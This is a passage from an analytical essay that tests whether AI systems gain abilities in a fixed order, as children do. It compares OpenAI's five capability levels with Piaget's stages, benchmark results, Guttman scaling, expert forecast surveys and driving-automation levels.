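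The analogy is stronger if the human order comes from the skills themselves. A child or a machine must be able to subtract to do long division, because subtraction is one of the steps. If conversation, reasoning, agency and invention were linked in the same way, every learner would acquire them in the same order. But the human order also depends partly on how brains and muscles grow, the sequence in which schools teach subjects, and legal limits such as the minimum age for signing a lease. Billions of children have learned to talk before they could run a company, but they all have the same kind of brain and body, so together they are only one example of how a learner can develop.

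### The case for raising AI like a child

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) argue that developers should build AI from simple abilities upwards. Before children can walk, they learn to recognise objects, move their hands, sit, crawl and stand. A standing child then notices that moving one leg forward stops her from falling. Stefik and Price think that reading, collaborating and doing expert work involve similar sequences of interdependent skills, and that mainstream developers overlook these by aiming straight for adult abilities. They would give an AI a body and a few innate skills, then let it learn from the world and from people.

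They illustrate the danger of skipping childhood with a system from Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford that wrote captions for photographs. It described one picture as a man riding a horse down a street, but both the man and the horse were bronze. Children play with toy animals and see statues, so they know that a real horse wouldn't stand still on a pedestal.

Stefik and Price acknowledge, however, that AIs developed in their preferred way had not surpassed pre-toddler children, while mainstream methods had already produced impressive and valuable systems. An AI can evidently skip much of child development and still gain many adult skills, although it may make some strange mistakes. Stefik and Price also point out that babies develop many abilities at once instead of finishing one before starting the next.

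### Piaget's stages

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed the best-known sequence of human development. He thought that children's reasoning passes through four stages:

1. In the sensorimotor stage, up to about age 2, infants learn through their senses and movements. They discover, for example, that a hidden toy still exists.
2. In the preoperational stage, up to about 7, children learn to use words and other symbols.
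3. In the concrete operational stage, up to about 11, they begin to reason systematically about things like number and quantity.
4. In the formal operational stage, they can reason about abstract and hypothetical questions.

Piaget accepted that the ages vary, but he held that every child goes through the stages in this order because each one builds on the last. His claim gives little support to the order of OpenAI's list, because all four of Piaget's stages are stages of reasoning and so mostly subdivide level 2.

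The first stage also consists largely of acting. A baby who pulls a blanket to bring a toy within reach is pursuing a goal but can hardly speak. Stefik and Price likewise place handling objects and taking several steps towards a goal before language in their route for AI. They show frames from an experiment by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, in which a toddler opens a cupboard for an adult whose hands are full. The toddler has to work out what the adult wants and act on it, which toddlers can do long before they can hold much of a conversation.

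The human order matches OpenAI's only if we date conversation from its first signs and agency from its adult form. Defenders of OpenAI's order could rightly reply that opening a cupboard is very different from working alone for several days, but a toddler's first words are also very different from a conversation with ChatGPT.

One child can also be at different stages on different tasks. In one of Piaget's experiments, a child saw two equal balls of clay, and the experimenter then rolled one into a sausage. Children typically understood by about 7 or 8 that the amount of clay hadn't changed, but didn't understand this about its weight until about 9 or 10, or its volume until about 11 or 12, even though the reasoning seems to be the same each time. A nine-year-old can therefore be in the third stage for amount but not for volume. Piaget called this horizontal *décalage*, from the French word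 for a gap or lag.

Even the age at which a single ability appears depends on the test. Piaget tested whether infants searched for hidden toys, which they start to do at about eight months. Later psychologists measured how long infants looked at surprising events, a much less demanding test. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites this later research for the view that infants know by three or four months that hidden objects still exist.

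### From novice to expert

The Dreyfus model, which the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus developed around 1980, describes how adults improve at a skill. In its best-known version, they progress through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor specified. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and an expert changes gear without thinking.

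This order applies within one skill, as Google DeepMind's levels of performance do. An expert driver can be a novice cook, and the model doesn't predict which skill a person will learn first. It therefore can't support an order that runs from conversation to invention.

The model also fits poorly with OpenAI's list because it places deliberate reasoning before intuition. According to the Dreyfus brothers, beginners follow rules step by step, while experts rely mostly on intuition. Language models developed in almost the opposite order. Pretraining gave them a quick sense of what a good answer looks like, and developers later trained them to work through problems in steps.

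### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but very little time to improve abstract thought. Crossing a room feels easy because we inherit most of the machinery for it. AI doesn't inherit that machinery, so it may develop a child's earliest skills last.

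In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in models that process both images and text. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities and assigned each ability to one of Piaget's stages, leaving out the preoperational stage because they saw it as transitional. For example, to test whether a model knows that hidden objects still exist, they showed it a video of someone hiding a ball under a cup and shuffling several cups, then asked where the ball was. They tested 230 models with 11 prompts.

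The table gives simple averages of the scores for each stage.

| Test-taker | Sensorimotor (5 abilities) | Concrete operational (4) | Formal operational (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| OpenAI o1 | 70% | 71% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 57% | 87% |
| InternVL3-78B | 72% | 64% | 62% |
| QVQ-72B | 70% | 67% | 58% |

o1 slightly outperformed people on the abilities that children are supposed to gain last, but was about 15 points behind on the others. Larger models tended to be better at the late abilities, but size helped much less with seven of the nine earlier ones. Larger models were even worse than smaller ones at seeing a scene from someone else's viewpoint.

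Li and colleagues found only weak correlations between most of the early abilities and the later ones. We would expect stronger correlations if the later abilities depended on the early ones, so this suggests that the models answered the harder questions in another way.

Some of the models' success was also superficial. The researchers altered 45 of the questions in ways that reversed the correct answer but left the scene looking much the same. Several models that did well on the original questions, including GPT-4o, did worse than chance on the altered ones. They seem to have relied on familiar patterns, so a high score doesn't always show that a model has the ability a child would use to answer the questions.

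There are two reasons to be cautious about the reversed order. First, InternVL3-78B and QVQ-72B did better on the early abilities than on the late ones. Second, the order depends on how Li and colleagues assigned abilities to stages. They put understanding other people's intentions and using tools in the last stage, yet the toddler at the cupboard already understood what the adult wanted. o1 scored 88% on intentions and 98% on tools. If both counted as early abilities, its advantage on late abilities would shrink from 20 points to 11, and mechanical reasoning would be the only late ability left.

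### Newer models and real children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of assigning stages by comparing models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tasks. The best models did well at vocabulary, understanding sentences and maths, but every model did about as well as guessing at mental rotation, which involves telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. Within maths, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions, which children learn later.

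Some results support the analogy. Larger models were more like children in which tasks they found difficult, and in maths and language the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger. So as these models improve, they become more like older children in some ways, but they lack a spatial skill that many young children have.

The gap in basic vision was wider still at the start of 2026. Chen and colleagues put together 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting the odd one out. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a smaller comparison with 80 children, in which most models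 did worse than the average three-year-old and Gemini scored about 20 points below typical six-year-olds.

This gap has since narrowed quickly. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported in August that its small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on the puzzles, compared with 28.9% for the earlier Qwen3.6-27B. The score on GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, rose only from 87.8% to 89.2% between the two models. Qwen's small models were therefore good at advanced science before they learned to do a young child's puzzles, the reverse of the human order.

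Qwen3.8-27B did better still, at 85.6%, when it could also run code. The Free Press Journal's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.8-Max, Its Most Capable AI Model Yet* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max on the puzzles when both could use Python. A model that writes a program to examine a picture is using programming, which most people never learn, to make up for weakness in a visual skill that people have as toddlers.

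The best models remain uneven. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% in research-level mathematics, but Scale Labs gives it 53.6 out of 100 on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of intuitive visual reasoning, just behind Gemini 4 Argon's 55.4.

### Training data in place of growing up

A child's brain keeps developing for two decades, but a language model's network normally has the same structure throughout training. What the model learns first depends mainly on its training data and on what the training rewards.

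Training on text and reinforcement learning both favour skills that people gain late. A model that learns to predict text learns a lot of law and chemistry because people write about what they had to study, but hardly anyone writes down how to tell a cup from its shadow. Reinforcement learning then improves models most where a computer can check the answers, as in maths and programming.

Text can even make up for missing sight. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model scored 42.9% on the MMMU benchmark without seeing the pictures. A model can learn a good deal of medicine from text alone, whereas a child has to learn to see before learning to interpret medical scans.

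Developers can also change the order. If a company trained a new model on visual puzzles first and legal documents later, the model would probably gain a toddler's skills first. The order in which today's models gained their abilities therefore partly reflects which data were plentiful and what customers would pay for.

### The order of learning within one model

Some evidence suggests that learning can follow a natural order. Children generally produce simple sentences like "The boy sang" at about 12 months, questions at about 30 months, and nested sentences like "The boy that I saw sang" at about 42 months. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) examined whether language models learn in a similar order.

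The researchers trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from different random starting points. After every 100 training steps, they gave each copy 96 language tests. Each test contained pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and the model passed a pair if it assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence. They considered a skill acquired once the model reached 90% of its final accuracy on that test.

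All the copies eventually did better than chance on 64 of the tests, and they acquired these skills in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74. Three of the tests corresponded to the three kinds of sentence above, and 46 of the 48 copies learned them in the same order as children. Three skills can come in six orders, so only about eight copies would have matched the children by chance.

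But scores on 95% of the tests began to rise within the first 300 steps, including those on tests that the models took longest to learn. Evanson and colleagues call this parallel learning, in which skills start to develop together but progress at different speeds. In sequential learning, by contrast, a complex skill wouldn't start to improve until the model had mastered the simpler ones. The models therefore learned the skills in a consistent order, but there was no sign that they had to finish learning one before starting the next.

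The match with children is also weaker than it looks. In a sentence such as "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" because the nearest noun, "lady", is singular. When the subject and the nearest noun differed in number, the 48 models did no better than chance on the nested sentences. They had learned a rule of thumb that usually works. A larger version of GPT-2, trained on over 200 times as much text, learned to handle these sentences.

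All 48 models also learned from the same text. The similarity in their learning order shows that the random starting point hardly matters, but different text might have produced a different order. The researchers couldn't tell whether models learn simple sentences first because they are simple or because they are common.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found a clearer case of one ability depending on others in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained AI systems to draw simple shapes with attributes such as colour and size, then asked for combinations missing from the training images. The systems became able to draw these combinations quite suddenly, once they could control each attribute well.

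The probabilities multiply, as they do for an agent that has to get every step right. With three independent attributes, a system that gets each one right half the time will produce only 12.5% of its drawings correctly, but at 95% per attribute it will produce 86% correctly. The compound skill appears late because it includes the others, and nobody can perform it more reliably than its hardest part.

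Even here, the training data influenced the order. It affected which attributes the systems learned first, and rarer attributes took longer to combine.

By the same reasoning, a system can't reliably complete a week-long project that requires planning, memory and tool use until it is reliable at all three. But this reasoning doesn't establish an order between two skills when neither includes the other, such as proving a theorem and managing an office.

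### Using childhood to find prerequisites

Child development is more useful for suggesting prerequisites than for predicting a sequence. If an agent keeps failing at long jobs, a psychologist might suspect its memory, its attention or its understanding of what people want, none of which appears on OpenAI's list. Researchers can then improve one of these and check whether the agent does better. But AI may not need every skill a child needs, because it might use a substitute, as Qwen's model did when it used code to help with visual puzzles.

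Childhood is an even worse guide to timing. A person usually takes about 25 years to go from first conversations to a doctorate. OpenAI released its preview of o1, which Sam Altman placed at level 2, less than two years after ChatGPT.

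## How an order could be tested, and what the record so far shows

A psychologist who thinks children learn arithmetic in a fixed order can test a whole school and look for exceptions. If multiplication always comes before long division, no child should be able to do long division but not multiply. Researchers can look for the same kind of exception among AI systems, such as a system that can innovate but can't act as an agent. They can also compare the dates on which AI reached each level, and check whether experts who forecast an order were right.

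### Looking for exceptions

In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman developed a way to test whether items form an order. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one, so readers can tell from a person's total score which items that person passed. If addition, multiplication and long division form such a scale, in that order, a pupil who passes two of the three must have passed addition and multiplication.

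If an AI system can either pass or fail each of OpenAI's five levels, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of results. If the levels are perfectly ordered, only six of these can occur: passing none, level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and so on up to all five.

Real results rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman used a measure of how close they come, the coefficient of reproducibility:

coefficient = 1 − errors / entries

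Each entry is one system's result on one level. A system's errors are the entries that differ from the pattern a perfect order predicts for the number of levels it passed. Researchers usually require a coefficient of at least 0.90.

Here is an illustration with six systems, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail. The grades for the last two are generous.

| System | Results on levels 1 to 5 | Predicted pattern | Errors |
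| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning model | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Agent built on a reasoning model | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 |
| Agent that also makes discoveries | 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 |
| Program that plays video games | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 |
| Protein-structure predictor | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 |

The game-playing program passes only one level, which in a perfect order would be level 1. It fails level 1 and passes level 3 instead, which counts as two errors. The protein predictor adds two more. With 4 errors in 30 entries, the coefficient is 0.87, just below the usual minimum.

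But small changes to the test can reverse this verdict.

| Version of the test | Errors | Entries | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The six systems above | 4 | 30 | 0.87 |
| Without the two specialist systems | 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| With two more ordinary chatbots | 4 | 40 | 0.90 |
| The six systems, with a more lenient way of counting errors | 2 | 30 | 0.93 |

The lenient method counts the fewest results that must change to fit a perfect order. The game-playing program passes only level 3, so it has one error. Changing that pass to a fail would leave it with no passes, which a perfect order allows.

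Part of the coefficient also isn't evidence for the order. None of the six systems passes level 5, so there can't be any errors on that level. Someone who ignored the order and guessed the more common result on each level would get 20 of the 30 entries right.

The most important choice is which systems to include. Anyone testing the claim that no AI of any kind can innovate without being able to converse has to include the protein predictor. If the claim covers only general-purpose models, they can leave it out, but should say so before running the test. Epoch AI, for example, states publicly that its capability index covers only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

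### Why a good fit doesn't prove dependence

If everyone in a town who has a dishwasher also has a fridge, the two appliances form a perfect Guttman scale. This happens because people buy the fridge first, even though a dishwasher works without one.

A further problem with testing AI models is that companies seldom remove an ability that customers like. If each new model keeps all the old abilities and adds another, the models will form a perfect scale whatever order the abilities were added in. Suppose a company had built agents first, then innovators, and added conversation last. Its first model would pass level 3, its second levels 3 and 4, and its third levels 3, 4 and 1, which would fit the order 3, 4, 1 perfectly.

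Testing one company's successive models shows only the order in which the company added the abilities. Systems that different people built in different ways are much more informative, which is why specialist systems are valuable evidence.

### When AI reached each level

This table gives two possible thresholds for each level and the date when a system based on a general-purpose language model first met each one. Other people would reasonably choose different thresholds.

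| Level | Low bar | Reached | High bar | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Chatbots | Converses usefully on many subjects | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | People can't tell it from a person | March 2025 (GPT-4.5) |
| 2. Reasoners | OpenAI's chief executive places it at level 2 | September 2024 (o1-preview) | Solves most problems on a test of research-level maths | Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5) |
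| 3. Agents | Operates a computer for a user | October 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Works for several days with little supervision | November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| 4. Innovators | Finds a modest result that is new to people | December 2023 (FunSearch) | Settles a famous open problem | September 2026 (OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents) |
| 5. Organisations | Runs a small shop for a month, at a loss | 2025 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Does all the work of a company | Not by December 2026 |

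With low bars, the order is chatbots, innovators, reasoners, agents, organisations. With high bars, reasoners move back ahead of innovators, but innovators still come before agents. The gap between innovators and agents is only about two months and may not be real. OpenAI's agents spent up to a week on the Navier–Stokes problem, so a judge who accepted that mathematicians were directing them could say AI reached both levels at once.

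Someone could also choose a low or high bar for each level separately, which gives 32 combinations. With these dates, only the combination with low bars for the first three levels and high bars for the last two produces OpenAI's order. Many people may picture the list this way, counting any program that clicks buttons as an agent but expecting an innovator to do something newsworthy.

Different low bars would change some of the dates. Reasoners would come before FunSearch if solving school maths problems were enough for level 2, and agents might also come before it if running a web search were enough for level 3. Companies also develop models in private, so the dates are when the public found out about an ability, which may be months after a model first had it.

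### The Turing test as a bar for conversation

The high bar for chatbots comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The study used the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must work out which is which. Jones and Bergen recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

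| AI system | How often judges chose it as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

The character was an introverted young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. When GPT-4.5 played this part, judges chose it more often than they chose the real person. Without those instructions, the same model did worse than the people it competed against. So whether GPT-4.5 reached the high bar depended on its instructions.

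The test also has little to do with how useful a conversation is. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judges correctly identified the human because that person didn't know something an AI would know. A chatbot therefore has to hide some of the knowledge that makes it helpful in order to pass.

An easier version of the Turing test gives an earlier date for level 1. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to only one partner, either a person or a machine, and judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. If that counts as passing, AI reached level 1 in May 2024, four months before o1-preview. If the judge has to compare two partners side by side, AI reached level 1 in March 2025, six months after o1-preview. Whether chatbots came before reasoners therefore depends on which version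 of the test is used.

### What experts expected in 2016

Forecasts test an order more fairly than past events do. An order is easy to find in hindsight, but forecasters can't adjust the criteria for each milestone to fit the dates.

In 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers took part in a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* It covered 32 milestones, and between 24 and 52 people gave dates for each. Levermore (2023) later judged which milestones AI had reached by February 2023. These are some of them, in the order that the researchers expected:

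| Milestone | Year by which researchers gave it an even chance | Reached by February 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | No |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 | Yes |
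| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | No |
| Win the Putnam maths competition | 2050 | No |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2059 | No |

The 352 researchers came close to predicting how many milestones AI would reach. Levermore estimates that they expected about nine, and he counted ten.

The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones AI would reach. AI had reached four of the eight milestones that they had given at least an even chance of being reached by then, and six of the other 24. To check the order more directly, we can pair every milestone in Levermore's full table that AI had reached with every one that it hadn't. Leaving out ties, the researchers had expected the reached milestone to come first in 105 of 162 pairs, or 65%, compared with about half for guesswork.

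Levermore also checked the researchers' forecasts using Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, while saying 50% every time would score 0.25. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31. He shuffled them only once, but both checks suggest that the expected order contained some information.

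AI progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Some of the verdicts are debatable, though. For example, three months after ChatGPT came out, Levermore decided that AI could not yet get high marks for a school history essay.

### What experts expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. This time it covered 39 tasks, including some that resemble OpenAI's levels 3 and 4.

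The researchers gave AI an even chance of building a payment website from scratch without human help, the kind of work an agent does, by 2028. They expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove publishable theorems and 27 to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They therefore expected agents about two decades before AI that could make major discoveries in mathematics, which matches OpenAI's order.

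OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem less than three years later. A strict judge might not count it, because the task required solving the problem without further human input and OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Even so, the task the researchers placed last of the 39 was far less than 27 years away.

The researchers had expected AI to write a good machine-learning paper eight years before it solved such a problem. Yet when agents worked on the questions from two unpublished papers in 2026, the papers' authors rejected both results. The eight-year gap has certainly gone, but the order hasn't clearly reversed, because AI may be able to write a good paper on an easier question.

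There are other reasons not to rely on the expected order:

- The forecasts contradict one another. The researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of solving a long-standing maths problem only by 2050. They also put the automation of every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Different people answered different questions, which may explain some of this.
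- The wording makes a large difference. Researchers who named a year for an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away on average. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.
- Individual forecasts can move a long way. In 2016 researchers expected an AI bestseller by 2049. In a 2019 survey, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes, they expected it by 2034.
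- Respondents may not know what AI can already do. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the 2023 survey, explain that they kept every task from 2016, even if AI had arguably done it. They compared 18 tasks with the first survey and found that the expected date had moved later for 15 of them, despite the progress in between.

Experts seem modestly able to predict which of two tasks AI will do first within the next few years, but their record gives little reason to trust an order that spans decades. OpenAI's executives also had a harder job, because they ordered whole kinds of ability, which are much vaguer than a specific task like folding laundry.

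### How driverless cars skipped a level

The levels of driving automation are the best-known numbered scale for a technology, and cars didn't reach them in order. Waymo opened a level 4 taxi service, with no driver, to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Honda began leasing the first car with an approved level 3 feature, which needs a person ready to take over, in March 2021. It leased about 100 of them in Japan, and the feature was for use in slow traffic on motorways.

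This broke no rule, since SAE International's numbers are only labels. A level 3 car needs a good way to hand control back to someone who may be watching a film. A taxi company that wants to do without drivers doesn't need that handover, so it can go straight to level 4.

However, Waymo skipped a product, not necessarily an ability. Its taxis steer, brake and respond to traffic without help, as the kind of car it skipped would also have to. Similarly, if a company released an AI innovator without ever selling an agent, the innovator might still be able to act as one.

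Under SAE International's scheme, manufacturers give each feature a level according to what they designed it to do, because no set of tests could settle the level conclusively. A test car designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even if a human sits behind the wheel, ready to step in, as drivers in Waymo's cars did for years. If we classified cars by what the human was doing, they would progress from supervised to unsupervised driving, which looks much more like a ladder.

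One car can have features at several levels, such as level 1 cruise control, level 3 driving in traffic jams and level 4 parking, so it makes little sense to assign a single level to the whole car. The same is true of an AI model that can work on software for a week but can't be trusted with a day of accounting.

Assigning levels by design works for cars because the level defines what the driver is responsible for. Assigning OpenAI's levels this way would be useless because any company can set out to design a model that innovates, so those levels need to be based on tests.

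### What a company would have to publish

A company that wants to justify a fixed order would first have to say which kind of order it means, because each kind has a different exception.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| AI reaches the lower level first | A system passes the higher level before any system passes the lower one |
| The higher level depends on the lower one | A system passes the higher level and fails the lower one, and its developers didn't use a lower-level system to build it |
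| The higher level is more difficult | Developers who start from the same model reach the higher level with less time and money |
| The higher level includes the lower one by definition | None |

The company would also have to publish its criteria before testing anything. It might require an agent to complete, without help, 40 out of 50 office projects that would each take a skilled person three days, and a reasoner to solve 70% of a secret set of doctorate-level problems. It should also name the kinds of system that count. An outside group should run the tests, because a company shouldn't judge its own results. OpenAI did so when it announced that it had built its AI research intern, though it may well be right.

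A proposed order should also explain why one level depends on another. For example, it could claim that no general-purpose system can complete three-day projects unless it can solve doctorate-level problems, because such projects regularly produce problems that are just as hard. This is more specific than "agents need reasoning", and researchers could test the explanation by checking how often such problems come up in those projects. OpenAI hasn't published anything this specific about its levels. The AI Futures Project has come closer, by explaining how automated coding should speed up the automation of research.

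Finally, researchers should try to build an agent that can't reason, because companies have little reason to sell one. A good experiment would start with two copies of the same pretrained model. Researchers would train one to reason and then to use tools. They would train the other on tools alone, with the same amount of computing power and no examples from a reasoning model. If the second copy passed the agent test but failed the reasoning test, agents wouldn't depend on reasoners. If it failed both, that would be evidence that they do, although a better method of training on tools might still produce an agent that can't reason.
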